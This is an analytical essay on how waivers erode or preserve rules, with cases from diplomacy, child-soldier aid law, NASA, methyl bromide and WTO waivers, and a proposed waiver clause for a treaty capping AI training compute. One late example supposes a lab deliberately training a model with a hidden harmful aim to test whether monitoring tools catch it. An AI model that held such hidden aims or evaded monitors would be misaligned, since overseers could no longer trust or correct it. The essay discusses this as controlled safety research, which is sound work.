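President Clinton signed the first waiver on 17 June 1999 (*Suspension of Limitation Under the Jerusalem Embassy Act*, Federal Register, 1999). Some members of Congress threatened to take away his waiver power. The second waiver, that December, "went largely unnoticed" (*Clinton Again Uses Waiver to Avoid Moving U.S. Embassy to Jerusalem*, Jewish Virtual Library). Presidents of both parties kept renewing the waiver until December 2018, signing 40 in 20 years if they skipped no period.

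This clause was much stricter than a bare override clause, since it had a required ground, a time limit and advance notice to Congress. These conditions did not stop a president who wanted to leave the embassy where it was, because he decided for himself whether the ground was met and Congress had no vote on the reasons he reported.

The rule was also constitutionally questionable. In May 1995 the Justice Department advised that a similar bill would invade the president's constitutional authority over diplomacy, and Clinton let the act become law without signing it. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a case about passports, the Supreme Court held that only the president may recognise foreign states and their territory. The penalty was clumsy too, because it would have taken money from American buildings around the world. A president who thought the move unwise, or the decision his to make,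 had little choice but to sign the waiver.

Some of the 40 waivers did not delay the move. The White House defended President Trump's first waiver, in June 2017, as a way to improve the chances of a peace deal, and said he still intended to move the embassy. That December he recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital and ordered the move, but signed another waiver because the embassy had not yet opened there. The embassy opened in May 2018. Trump then signed two more waivers because the act counts the ambassador's residence as part of the embassy, and Jerusalem had no official residence yet.

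The six-month limit did bring the question back to each president, although for 18 years the only result was another signed waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *Jerusalem* reports that the December 2017 deadline apparently helped determine when Trump made his decision.

### Waivers that carry out a policy

A government can also use waivers to keep a promise. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American sanctions remained law, and the president waived them while Iran complied. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Waives Sanctions Under Iran Deal* (2017) explains that the president had to renew most of these waivers every 120 days. Trump renewed them in May 2017 although he had repeatedly denounced the deal. In this case, frequent waivers were a sign that the agreement was working. When he left the deal in May 2018, he could bring the sanctions back without new legislation by no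 longer renewing the waivers.

A waiver with no end date stays in force if nobody acts, whereas inaction would have restored the sanctions on Iran. In October 2026 Trump waived new sanctions and tariffs on Russia by an executive order that set no expiry, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Waives New Russia Sanctions as Rubio Cites 60-Day Review* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, spoke of a review after 60 days, but the sanctions will stay waived if nobody acts after it.

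### The Child Soldiers Prevention Act

Congress passed the Child Soldiers Prevention Act (CSPA) in 2008 to stop American military aid from reaching governments that use children under 18 as soldiers. Each year the State Department lists governments whose forces, or armed groups they support, recruit or use child soldiers. In the following fiscal year, these governments may not receive several kinds of military aid and training, or licences to buy American military equipment commercially. The president may waive the ban, in whole or in part, if he determines that doing so is in the national interest.

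The act offers something most waiver records lack, which is an estimate of everything the rule would have blocked. The number of countries excused each year gives a rather mild picture:

| Year of the list | Countries listed | Countries given a full or partial waiver |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 | 7 |
| 2022 | 12 | 5 |
| 2023 | 17 | 8 |

The 2019 figures come from Common Dreams' *For 9th Straight Year, US Grants Waivers to Countries* (2019) and the 2023 figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2023). Air Force Times' *US cuts military funding to 7 countries for use of child soldiers* (2022) reported seven countries without a waiver in 2022, a record at the time. Across the three lists, presidents excused 20 of 40 countries.

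The Stimson Center's *Data and Trends* estimates that waivers released about 97% of the arms sales and aid covered by the law, worth more than $7 billion over 14 years. Another Stimson Center study, Fletcher and Stohl's *Waiving Away the Problem*, counts 160 waivers and puts the share at about 94% under Obama, 97% under Trump's first administration and 99% under Biden at the time of writing. These are estimates because the Stimson Center has to assemble them from scattered government documents.

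The two measures differ because presidents mostly refused waivers to countries that were not going to receive covered aid. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States planned covered aid for only four of the 12 countries on the 2022 list: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and Yemen. President Biden granted waivers to all four, so the record number of refusals that year blocked no planned aid. Inkstick's *A record number of countries are using child soldiers* reported that two years earlier the government had requested covered aid for eight of the 14 listed countries. Waivers would therefore have made little difference to the other six.

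The Stimson Center's *U.S. Child Soldiers Prevention Act*, a review of the law's first five years, found that the United States authorised nearly $1 billion in military assistance and withheld roughly $35 million. Most of the assistance went to governments that Washington wanted as partners, and Somalia and Yemen accounted for about two-thirds of the total authorised. Successive administrations waived the rule when it conflicted with their other aims, citing the need to fight terrorism or to make foreign armies more professional.

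Some of the waivers went to countries where the problem was severe. In 2022 the United Nations verified that armed forces and groups had recruited or used 1,545 children in the DRC and 1,094 in Somalia, two of the highest figures in the world. Armed groups, not governments, recruited most of the children the UN counted worldwide, so these figures do not measure the conduct of the governments that received the waivers.

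### Conditions, lists and late paperwork

Congress tightened the waiver clause in an amendment that took effect in January 2019. The president now also has to certify that the foreign government "is taking effective and continuing steps to address the problem of child soldiers". The share of aid released did not fall afterwards, and under Biden it was higher than before. The countries on the list also changed, so this comparison does not isolate the amendment's effect. The extra condition may have made so little difference because the president both wants the waiver and certifies that the condition has been met.

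In the same amendment, Congress extended the law to cover police and other security forces. Until 2019, the State Department had left Afghanistan off the list by interpreting the law to exclude the Afghan forces known to use children. Afghanistan was listed after the change, and Trump gave it a waiver the same year. Aid continued, but the president now had to sign the decision to allow it.

Leaving a country off the list has the same effect as a waiver but leaves no record of one. Fletcher and Stohl report that State Department officials wanted to list Saudi Arabia in 2019, after reports that it had paid and trained Sudanese forces that included teenagers, but that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo overruled them. The Congressional Research Service adds that some omissions have innocent causes, such as different reporting periods or definitions. But whoever decides whether a rule applies can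 avoid having to waive it by deciding that it doesn't apply. Anthropic worried about the same incentive, observing that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold.

The government has also fallen behind schedule. The law required the 2025 list by 30 June 2025 and decisions on waivers by 30 September, but the Stimson Center notes that the list came out on 19 February 2026. The Federal Register (2026) published the waivers on 6 March. Rubio signed them under authority that Trump had delegated in August 2025, six months before the list became public. He excused Ethiopia and Libya in full, the DRC, Somalia, Syria and Yemen in part, and Russia only for licences connected with the International Space Station.

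The 2026 list appeared on 11 October, ten days after its restrictions were due to begin, according to Naija News' *US Blacklists Nigeria Over Child Soldiers, Threatens To Cut Military Support* (2026). A government that learns of a ban after its start date has had no chance to avoid it by changing its conduct. allAfrica's *U.S. Places Nigeria Among Countries Allowing Recruitment of Child Soldiers* lists the 14 countries, which no longer include Libya or Syria.

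### Did withholding aid work?

A waiver does harm only if the rule would have achieved something without it. Fletcher and Stohl cite three cases where they think pressure under the act worked, but the payments recorded in the Stimson Center's own five-year review complicate two of them.

The DRC is the most convincing case. Five days after the Obama administration announced in 2012 that it would withhold part of the country's military aid, the Congolese government signed a UN plan to stop using child soldiers. According to the review, the US withheld about $10 million from the DRC over five years and authorised $13.5 million, so the amount withheld was substantial. However, five days is a short time to negotiate such a plan, so the government had probably been close to signing already.

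Chad signed a similar plan a year after it first appeared on the list, but the United States had not withheld anything from it. If the act helped, it was by naming the country and leaving open the threat of a later cut. In 2013 the Obama administration withheld all covered aid from Rwanda over its support for the M23, a Congolese rebel group. The M23 surrendered within weeks, but it had just lost to a UN-supported offensive. The review puts the amount withheld from Rwanda over the period at $1,464, so any effect must have come from the public rebuke.

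A country that had received several waivers did not always get more. Mali received waivers after the 2017, 2018 and 2019 lists and a partial one in 2021, but none after the lists of 2022 to 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker*. Soldiers had seized power there in 2020 and again in 2021, and relations with Washington collapsed. Syria, by contrast, had no waiver after the 2023 list and received one only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. American interests explain the decisions on both countries better than a habit of waiving the rule.

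### What a count leaves out

The child soldiers law is unusual because the Stimson Center has estimated what it should have blocked. Most agencies publish at best the waivers they grant, and that number alone can describe very different rules. Suppose that two rules each produce ten waivers in a year:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that would like to be excused | 100 | 10 |
| Expect a refusal and never ask | 70 | 0 |
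| Ask and receive a refusal | 20 | 0 |
| Receive a waiver | 10 | 10 |
| Share of those wanting to be excused that the rule still binds | 90% | 0% |

Rule A restrains nine in ten of the companies that want to escape it, while Rule B restrains none. Publishing refusals would help distinguish the two rules, because officials grant a third of the requests under Rule A and all of them under Rule B. But the approval rate still leaves out the 70 companies that never asked. Measuring a rule's effect requires knowing how many companies wanted a waiver, and those that were deterred from asking have no reason to say so.

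The 97% figure for child soldiers has the same problem. It covers only governments that were on the list, so it would leave out any government that stopped recruiting children to stay off the list, even though that would be a success for the law.

A high rate of waivers may also mean that the rule was badly drafted, as the Jerusalem act arguably was. One sign of bad drafting is that officials of different parties, facing different pressures, all waive the rule and nothing bad follows. Another is that they are willing to ask for a better rule. Bad drafting is a less likely explanation for the waivers under the child soldiers law, because presidents have defended them case by case and Congress, which could have narrowed the ban, instead tightened the conditions in 2018.

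### Emergencies and human rights treaties

Human rights treaties show that frequent formal waivers can even be a sign of respect for a rule. Several let a government "derogate", or suspend some civil and political liberties, during an emergency. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the government must officially proclaim an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation", and may restrict rights only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends. It may never suspend certain rights, including the right not to be tortured.

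In *Emergency and Escape*, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss (2011) assembled worldwide data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007 to compare governments that gave notice of a derogation during an emergency with those that did not. They argue that derogating is a rational response to uncertainty at home. A formal notice gives a government time and legal cover if it expects voters, courts or interest groups to challenge its emergency measures, but is of little use to a government that nobody can challenge.

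The data fit this argument. Democracies and states whose courts can check the executive were more likely to derogate in emergencies. Counting derogations alone would therefore make some of the more law-abiding governments look like the worst offenders and miss those that locked up their opponents without telling anyone.

This evidence shows who derogates but leaves open whether people are safer because their government gave notice. A British case suggests how notice can help. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory and quashed the derogation order. The detainees could still have sued if the government had not derogated,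 but the formal notice set out a justification that judges could test.

However, giving notice of an emergency does not guarantee that it ends. When Israel joined the Covenant in 1991, it gave notice of a derogation based on a state of emergency it had declared in 1948. Like the embassy waivers, such an exception can stay public and formally valid for decades.

### NASA and the booster seals

Engineering waivers are a harder test than diplomatic ones because a wrong decision can destroy the machine. The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. NASA required a backup for any part whose failure would destroy the shuttle, and the second ring was meant to be that backup. By the end of 1982, engineers had concluded that the second ring might not hold and had reclassified the joint as having no backup. In March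 1983, NASA waived the requirement so that the shuttle could keep flying.

Hot gas then damaged the rings on several flights. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the first ring in a nozzle joint had failed to seal and that gas had begun to erode the second. In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, which in principle barred further flights until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for every flight that followed. Six flights returned safely, but on the seventh *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint between two booster segments rather than a nozzle joint, but the rings were of the same kind.

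The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded in 1986 that managers had apparently waived launch constraints "at the expense of flight safety". It found that the senior officials responsible for approving the flight had not known about the constraint or the six waivers, and that no procedure required all levels of management to consider such constraints and waivers.

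Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, described how earlier flights came to count as evidence of safety. On a flight in January 1985, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong that nobody understood. The safe return of earlier flights did not show that later flights with eroded rings would be safe.

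### How deviations came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) assuming that the waivers broke NASA's rules, as the commission's report had led many readers to think. In the archives she found that issuing a waiver was a regular procedure, with forms, reviews and signatures, and that the managers had mostly followed it.

Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers saw a sign of danger, such as a scorched O-ring, and officially recorded that the risk had risen. They studied the evidence and concluded that the damage was tolerable. Managers then formally accepted the risk, the shuttle flew, and the new level of damage became the standard for judging the next flight. Each decision looked reasonable to the people making it because it departed only slightly from the last, but by 1986 NASA was tolerating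 damage it would have rejected at the start.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers hid a danger to protect the launch schedule, as the commission suspected, NASA needed more honest managers and better reporting. If they sincerely followed a procedure that led them to keep redefining danger as normal, honesty would not have been enough. The evidence supports parts of both. Senior officials did not know about the waivers, which was a failure of reporting, but engineers discussed the damage itself openly at reviews. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather, and their own managers overruled them.

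Vaughan's account is the best evidence that each waiver makes the next easier to grant. But it covers only one organisation, chosen because it failed, so it cannot show how often a series of waivers ends harmlessly.

### What the Columbia board counted

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003 because foam from the external fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, or about 77%. NASA had left more than 36% of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

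A high number of waivers was partly unavoidable. NASA granted them when it could not redesign or replace a part, and some parts, such as the wing, cannot have a backup. Thousands of waived parts flew without incident on more than 100 missions, so a waiver on a given part was a weak predictor of disaster. The age of the waivers is more troubling. An old waiver may still be sound, but if nobody has reviewed it for ten years, NASA cannot know whether later flights have undermined the reasons for it.

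A rule can erode without anyone waiving it, as the space shuttle's foam loss shows. NASA's design requirements did not allow the external tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which there were usable images. Over the years, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue to handle between flights. A count of waivers would not have included this tolerated breach.

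### Waivers in rules for government AI

Rules on governments' own use of AI now give officials similar powers. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, replacing a 2024 Biden administration memorandum. The new memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They must stop using any system that does not comply.

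An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a specific system after determining in writing, based on an assessment of that system's risks, that one of two grounds applies. The first is that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, which requires comparing the dangers of following the practice with those of waiving it. The second is that the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This ground is much broader, because almost any safeguard impedes operations to some degree.

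The officer who grants waivers works for the agency that wants to use the system and is also responsible for promoting AI there. The same arrangement failed to restrain waivers under the child soldiers law, where the official who decided whether a waiver was justified also wanted it granted. The memorandum does require agencies to track their waivers centrally and report them to OMB, so OMB will at least know the total.

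The waiver total will be hard to interpret because an agency can avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a system is not high-impact, much as the State Department could leave a country off its list. Limited pilot programmes can also be exempt from the minimum practices under certain conditions. An agency with no waivers might have complied fully, or it might have classified its riskiest systems as not high-impact. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to see how many systems the agency considered high-impact and which ones it decided were not.

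The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's rule on autonomous weapons, generally requires a group of senior officials to approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, both before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense may waive this review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver does not remove the separate legal review or the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

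The deputy secretary thus waives the examination itself. A waived O-ring constraint at least left a record of what the engineers had found, but when a review is waived, senior officials may never learn whether the weapon would have passed. A military will also claim the ground for this waiver most readily in wartime, when mistakes with a new weapon could do the most harm. The directive does not require the department to publish its approvals or waivers, so the public cannot know how many of each it has granted.

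### Europe's derogation and an American proposal

The European Union's AI Act has a narrower exception. The act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control critical infrastructure, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. Under Article 46, a national authority may let a specific system onto its market before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, health, or key infrastructure. The permission lasts only while the provider completes the assessment.

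Under Article 46, the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the act's substantive requirements. The article therefore allows a delay in the paperwork but does not waive those requirements. The authority must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If one of them does, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified.

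In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission, as long as they request it without undue delay during or after the use. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. This rule gives police a reason to think before they claim urgency, but its force depends on whether they can discard what they have learned, since an officer cannot forget the name of a suspect the system helped identify.

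Most of the duties that Article 46 would relax do not yet apply, so it has no record comparable to the American ones. The British detention case suggests that the published reasons for permissions may matter more than the number granted, because a court or a rival government can challenge those reasons.

The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, remains a proposal. It would let companies that develop or use AI apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal regulations. An applicant would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and how it would limit them. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

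The agency that enforces the regulation would review the application, but if it did not respond in time, the White House office could presume the agency had no objection. An understaffed agency could lose control of its own rules by falling behind. If the agency refused in time, the company could appeal to the White House office, which could overturn the refusal. The final decision would therefore lie with an office whose job includes promoting American technology and that does not have to deal with the accidents the regulation was meant to prevent.

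Under the bill, the office would also report to Congress on regulations that lawmakers should amend or repeal in light of the waivers. This is sensible when a waiver has shown that a regulation is badly drafted, but a two-year trial without an accident is weak evidence about rare disasters. If an activity has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident, a company that carries it out for two years has about a 98% chance of avoiding one. Even if ten companies did the same, there would be about an 82% chance that none had a serious accident, and Congress could then repeal the regulation for everyone.

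## Procedures that limit the misuse of waivers

Under the SANDBOX bill, an agency that misses its deadline could lose its say over a waiver. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, puts the burden on the applicant instead. Its parties banned one of these chemicals, methyl bromide, but allowed waivers for uses with no good alternative. The amount waived fell from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to less than three tonnes in 2025.

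### How the methyl bromide exemptions work

Farmers inject methyl bromide, a toxic gas, into soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and diseases. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to end production and imports by January 2005 and developing countries by January 2015. Article 2H lets the parties permit the amount needed for uses they agree are critical. The protocol calls these permissions exemptions, but they work as waivers because each covers named uses in one country for one year.

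The parties agreed on a test in 1997, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes. Under UNEP's *Decision IX/6*, a use is critical only if the government requesting the exemption determines two things:

- Going without methyl bromide for that use would cause a significant market disruption.
- The user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop.

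Even then, the parties should permit new production only if users have taken every feasible step to reduce use and emissions, existing stocks cannot meet the need, and the country is working to develop alternatives and get them approved.

Governments nominate an amount for each use. A committee of specialists under the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reviews the nominations, and the parties decide on them at their meeting. In TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the committee explains that it may recommend a smaller amount when a government has not shown that it lacks alternatives for the full amount. If the committee cannot judge a request, it asks for more information.

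The reviewers check every part of the test except market disruption. That is the vaguest criterion, and the government seeking the exemption judges it for itself.

### The dispute over American requests

For 2005, governments submitted more than 140 nominations for about 18,700 tonnes, of which the United States requested 10,754. The parties failed to agree in November 2003 and held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004. According to India Environment Portal's *Disruptive US*, they allowed 11 countries a total of 13,438 tonnes, including 8,942 for the United States. In UNEP's *Annex II*, tomatoes, strawberries, peppers and cucurbits (the melon and cucumber family) account for 78% of the American amount, and ham smokehouses for 0.907 tonnes.

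In November 2004 the parties raised the American exemption to 37% of the country's 1991 consumption, according to *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) by the campaign group Pesticide Action Network. The protocol had required developed countries to cut consumption to 30% by 2003, so the exemption for the first year of the ban was larger than the previous year's limit. Monica Moore, a co-director of the group, had called the March decision unfair to Latin American countries that had made good progress in giving up methyl bromide. American officials stressed that the chemical's uses differed from those of chemicals the parties had exempted before, and that the parties had recognised this when they wrote the test.

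The parties compromised by capping new production separately at 30% of the 1991 level, or about 7,600 tonnes for the United States. Growers had to take the rest from stocks. The parties also postponed an American proposal for multi-year exemptions.

The condition on stocks proved weak. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the entire American exemption for 2005, yet the parties still allowed new production. TEAP notes that private owners hold the stocks and may not make them readily available for critical uses, in which case their unwillingness to sell can help justify new production.

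The European Union applied the test a second time. The parties had allowed its members 4,393 tonnes for 2005, but the European Commission's *Commission Decision* permitted only 2,777 because alternatives had become more common since governments prepared their requests.

### Why the tonnage fell

The table gives the total that the parties approved for each year, in tonnes. The figures come from TEAP, except the last, which comes from UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

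| Year | Approved | Year | Approved | Year | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 2012 | 1,261 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2018 | 245 | 2025 | 2.85 |

The total rose in 2015 because the ban reached developing countries, and Argentina, China and Mexico obtained exemptions.

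The approved tonnage fell mainly because governments asked for less. Each year from 2005 to 2013, the parties approved between 80% and 96% of what developed countries requested. The conditions on exemptions probably contributed to the decline, since countries had to report their use, support research into alternatives and submit a plan for phasing out the chemical. But alternatives might have spread anyway, and growers could use old stocks. The United States reported using 7,170 tonnes under its exemption in 2005, while private stocks fell by about 3,000 tonnes.

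Renewals could also become routine. Canada received an exemption for 5.261 tonnes of methyl bromide every year from 2015 to 2020 for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island. Growers elsewhere had switched to other fumigants, but the island's government, concerned about groundwater, accepts only mixtures containing methyl bromide. The applicant's own rules therefore helped make the use critical. Canada later reduced its requests, and TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) records that the last nomination came in 2025.

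The protocol also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, such as fumigating goods for export. This exemption covers a class of uses and has no yearly test, cap or end date. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, half of what the parties approved for critical uses in 2005. TEAP considers several alternatives at least as effective for pre-shipment treatment and suggests limiting the exemption to quarantine.

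### Waivers at the World Trade Organization

The 1994 agreement that created the WTO has a more general waiver rule. Under Article IX, members may waive an obligation only in "exceptional circumstances". They have up to 90 days to seek consensus, after which three-quarters of all members can approve the waiver. The decision must state the circumstances that justify the waiver, its conditions and its end date. If a waiver lasts longer than a year, members must review it annually and may change or end it.

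WTO waivers must have an end date, which the older GATT rules did not require. In 1955 the United States obtained a GATT waiver with no end date for its restrictions on farm imports, and the waiver lasted about 40 years.

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to waive patents and other intellectual property rules for products used against COVID-19. In June 2022 members agreed on a much narrower waiver that covered only vaccine patents. It mainly relaxed the rule that production under a compulsory licence, which lets a manufacturer use a patent without its owner's consent, must mostly serve the home market. The waiver lasts five years, with annual reviews. Only developing countries may use it, and they must notify the WTO.

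A World Trade Organization waiver needs the approval of three-quarters of members, which meant 123 of 164 in 2022. About two-thirds of members call themselves developing countries, so the countries that stood to benefit from the COVID-19 vaccine patent waiver could not have passed it alone. Members sought consensus instead of voting, as they have on waivers since 1995, and this allowed governments with large drug companies to hold out for a narrower text.

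By June 2022, vaccines were no longer scarce in most places, and no government appears to have used the waiver. The procedure prevented a broad or permanent exception, but also delayed help until it was of little use. It is uncertain how much a faster decision would have helped, because manufacturers also needed ingredients and technical knowledge.

### Nine safeguards and their costs

Requiring applicants to prove specific grounds stops governments from trading waivers as favours, which an override clause without such grounds allows. However, some worthwhile requests fail because their benefits are hard to prove in advance. The grounds must also exclude problems the applicant created, such as the Canadian restriction on other fumigants.

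Independent technical review prevents applicants from judging their own claims. Reviewers need time, money and access to confidential information, and they sometimes reject harmless requests.

A voting threshold that a waiver's beneficiaries cannot meet by themselves stops them from excusing one another, but it also lets the other voters demand unrelated concessions. Ending a waiver should take fewer votes than granting it, because otherwise the beneficiaries can block its repeal, as they can with India's exemption from nuclear trade rules.

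Limiting a waiver's scope keeps the applicant from using it for something the reviewers never considered. The parties to the Montreal Protocol approved exemptions for methyl bromide crop by crop, whereas the quarantine exemption covers treatments that nobody examines individually. Narrow waivers lead to more applications and some disputes over what each waiver covers.

An expiry date makes the applicant justify the waiver again, so the waiver cannot continue unnoticed like the NASA waivers that nobody reviewed for ten years. It also makes investment riskier for people who rely on the waiver, which presumably explains the American request for longer exemptions. An expiry date works only if renewal requires new evidence. Otherwise renewal can become routine, as it did when presidents renewed the Jerusalem embassy waiver for two decades.

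A cap on total use addresses cases where each waiver looks reasonable alone but the waivers together defeat the rule. The methyl bromide exemptions for 2005 had a cap on new production, but no declining limit on the overall amount. A cap may force the parties to refuse a better request because earlier ones have used up the allowance, and it encourages applicants to file early.

Publication exposes secret bargains and breaches. UNEP's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) lists Argentina as having consumed methyl bromide in 2025, when its limit was zero, and its explanation is still pending. A similar entry for Sri Lanka turned out to be an error in reporting quarantine treatment. For AI, publication could reveal security weaknesses or help a rival reproduce an experiment, so some details would have to stay confidential.

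Giving third parties a voice in waiver decisions makes it harder to shift risks onto people outside the agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that want no methyl bromide for themselves still help decide whether others get exemptions. It is hard to choose who should represent outsiders, since some governments would object for reasons unrelated to safety. But outsiders with no voice are in the same position as Pakistan, which could not vote on India's exemption from nuclear export rules.

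Reviewing a waiver after it is granted catches broken promises and lets the parties correct mistakes. It requires inspectors and records, and is much less useful when the harm is irreversible. Reviewers therefore need the power to stop the activity while it is under way.

### The example clause rewritten

The example treaty capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP "unless both agree otherwise". A version with the nine safeguards might read as follows, although the numbers are only illustrative:

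> Neither state may carry out or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP without a waiver under this article. The requesting state must prove that the run serves safety research or medicine, that no run within the cap would serve the same purpose, and that the run poses no serious risk to people in any country. A panel of nine independent specialists, at most two from any one country, must report within 45 days, and the states may not grant a waiver without a favourable report. Both states and at least eight members of a council of 12 other states must approve the waiver, and either state, or any five council members, may end it. The waiver covers one run at one site, for a stated purpose and amount of computation, and does not permit anyone to release, copy or further train the model. It ends 90 days after the run begins, and the state must then delete the model unless it has obtained a new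 waiver. All runs under waivers in a calendar year may use at most 10^25 FLOP in total. The panel must publish the request when it arrives, and its report and the votes, with reasons, at least 14 days before the run begins. Only the panel may withhold details for security. Anyone may submit evidence in the first 21 days, and the panel must respond to it in its report. The panel must inspect the run and report on it within 60 days after the waiver ends. A state that breaks the conditions may not request another waiver for two years. The two states may not change the rights of council members under this article without those members' consent.

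Paragraph 10 makes the council members' rights irrevocable without their consent, so Article 37 of the Vienna Convention prevents the two states from removing those rights by amendment. The two states might still try to end the whole treaty, but they could not then claim that the cap remained in force.

The permitted grounds for a waiver leave out national security because American presidents have found similarly broad grounds easy to meet. The omission might make the agreement less attractive to governments, which will want some way to respond to threats. The emergency procedure discussed below is one way to address that concern.

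Unlike the carveouts in the MIRI draft, a waiver under this clause always needs a vote, an end date and publication.

### A safety experiment above the cap

Suppose an American laboratory wants to train a model with a deliberately hidden harmful aim, to test whether its monitoring tools can detect such aims in larger models. It requests 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half its rated speed could perform in about a week.

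The United States files the request on day 0, and the panel publishes it. Researchers in other countries suggest several smaller runs instead. The laboratory replies with evidence that its tools work well on every model below the cap, so smaller runs cannot show where the tools begin to fail. The panel accepts this, but finds that 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to test for a change. On day 45 it recommends the smaller amount, provided that the cluster has no internet connection and inspectors from both states are present.

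On day 60 both states and nine of the 12 council members approve the waiver, and the panel publishes the votes. The run starts on day 74, takes about five days and uses a fifth of the year's total allowance. The laboratory tests its tools until day 164 and then deletes the model. The panel reports by day 224.

If the model proves commercially valuable, the company still has to delete it, because profit is not a ground for a new waiver. This would be hard to enforce because inspectors cannot easily prove that nobody kept a copy. The cluster must therefore be isolated before training begins. Even then, the researchers will remember what they learned, and some of it might help them build more capable models.

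Requiring extra approvals also blocks some harmless requests. Suppose, as before, that each decision-maker approves 20% of dangerous requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the two states always make the same errors, while the panel's and the council's errors are independent.

| Who must approve | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both states | 20% | 20% |
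| Both states and the panel | 4% | 36% |
| Both states, the panel and the council | 0.8% | 49% |

Refusing half of all harmless requests would be a heavy burden on ordinary medical research, and the council may add less protection than the table shows because it relies on the panel's report. The parties could reasonably skip the council's vote for small, low-risk runs, but the additional refusals are probably justified for an experiment that might cause a catastrophe.

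### When review is too slow

Existing procedures are slow compared with AI development. Canada's nomination for 2025 was due in January 2024, the specialists met in March, and the parties decided that autumn. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The 74-day wait in the example would put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals were free to continue.

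Under a shared cap, however, both countries have to wait, so the delay mainly postpones the benefits of the run and doesn't put either country far behind the other. The delay matters more if a country outside the agreement is catching up, or if the run is needed to deal with an immediate danger. Governments could respond to many emergencies with existing models, since the example caps only training.

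Under the Montreal Protocol, UNEP's *Decision IX/7* allows a party to use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after notifying the protocol's secretariat. The secretariat and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel then evaluate the use under the ordinary criteria, and the next meeting of the parties reviews it. Twenty tonnes is about 0.1% of the amount the parties approved for 2005, so even a mistaken decision does limited harm.

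A size limit provides less protection for AI because a single model could be dangerous. An emergency waiver that lapses unless confirmed is also weak if the training finishes first. The thirty-day emergency change in the MIRI draft has this problem. An emergency paragraph for the rewritten clause could therefore limit what happens to the model as well as how long the permission lasts:

- Both states and three panel members on duty may approve a run of at most 2 × 10^24 FLOP within 48 hours, to counter an immediate threat to life.
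- The model stays on an isolated cluster, and anyone who uses it needs approval from both states and the panel members on duty.
- The waiver lapses after 14 days unless the full panel and the council confirm it. If it lapses, the state must delete the model.
- The run counts toward the annual limit, and neither state may use the emergency procedure twice for the same threat.

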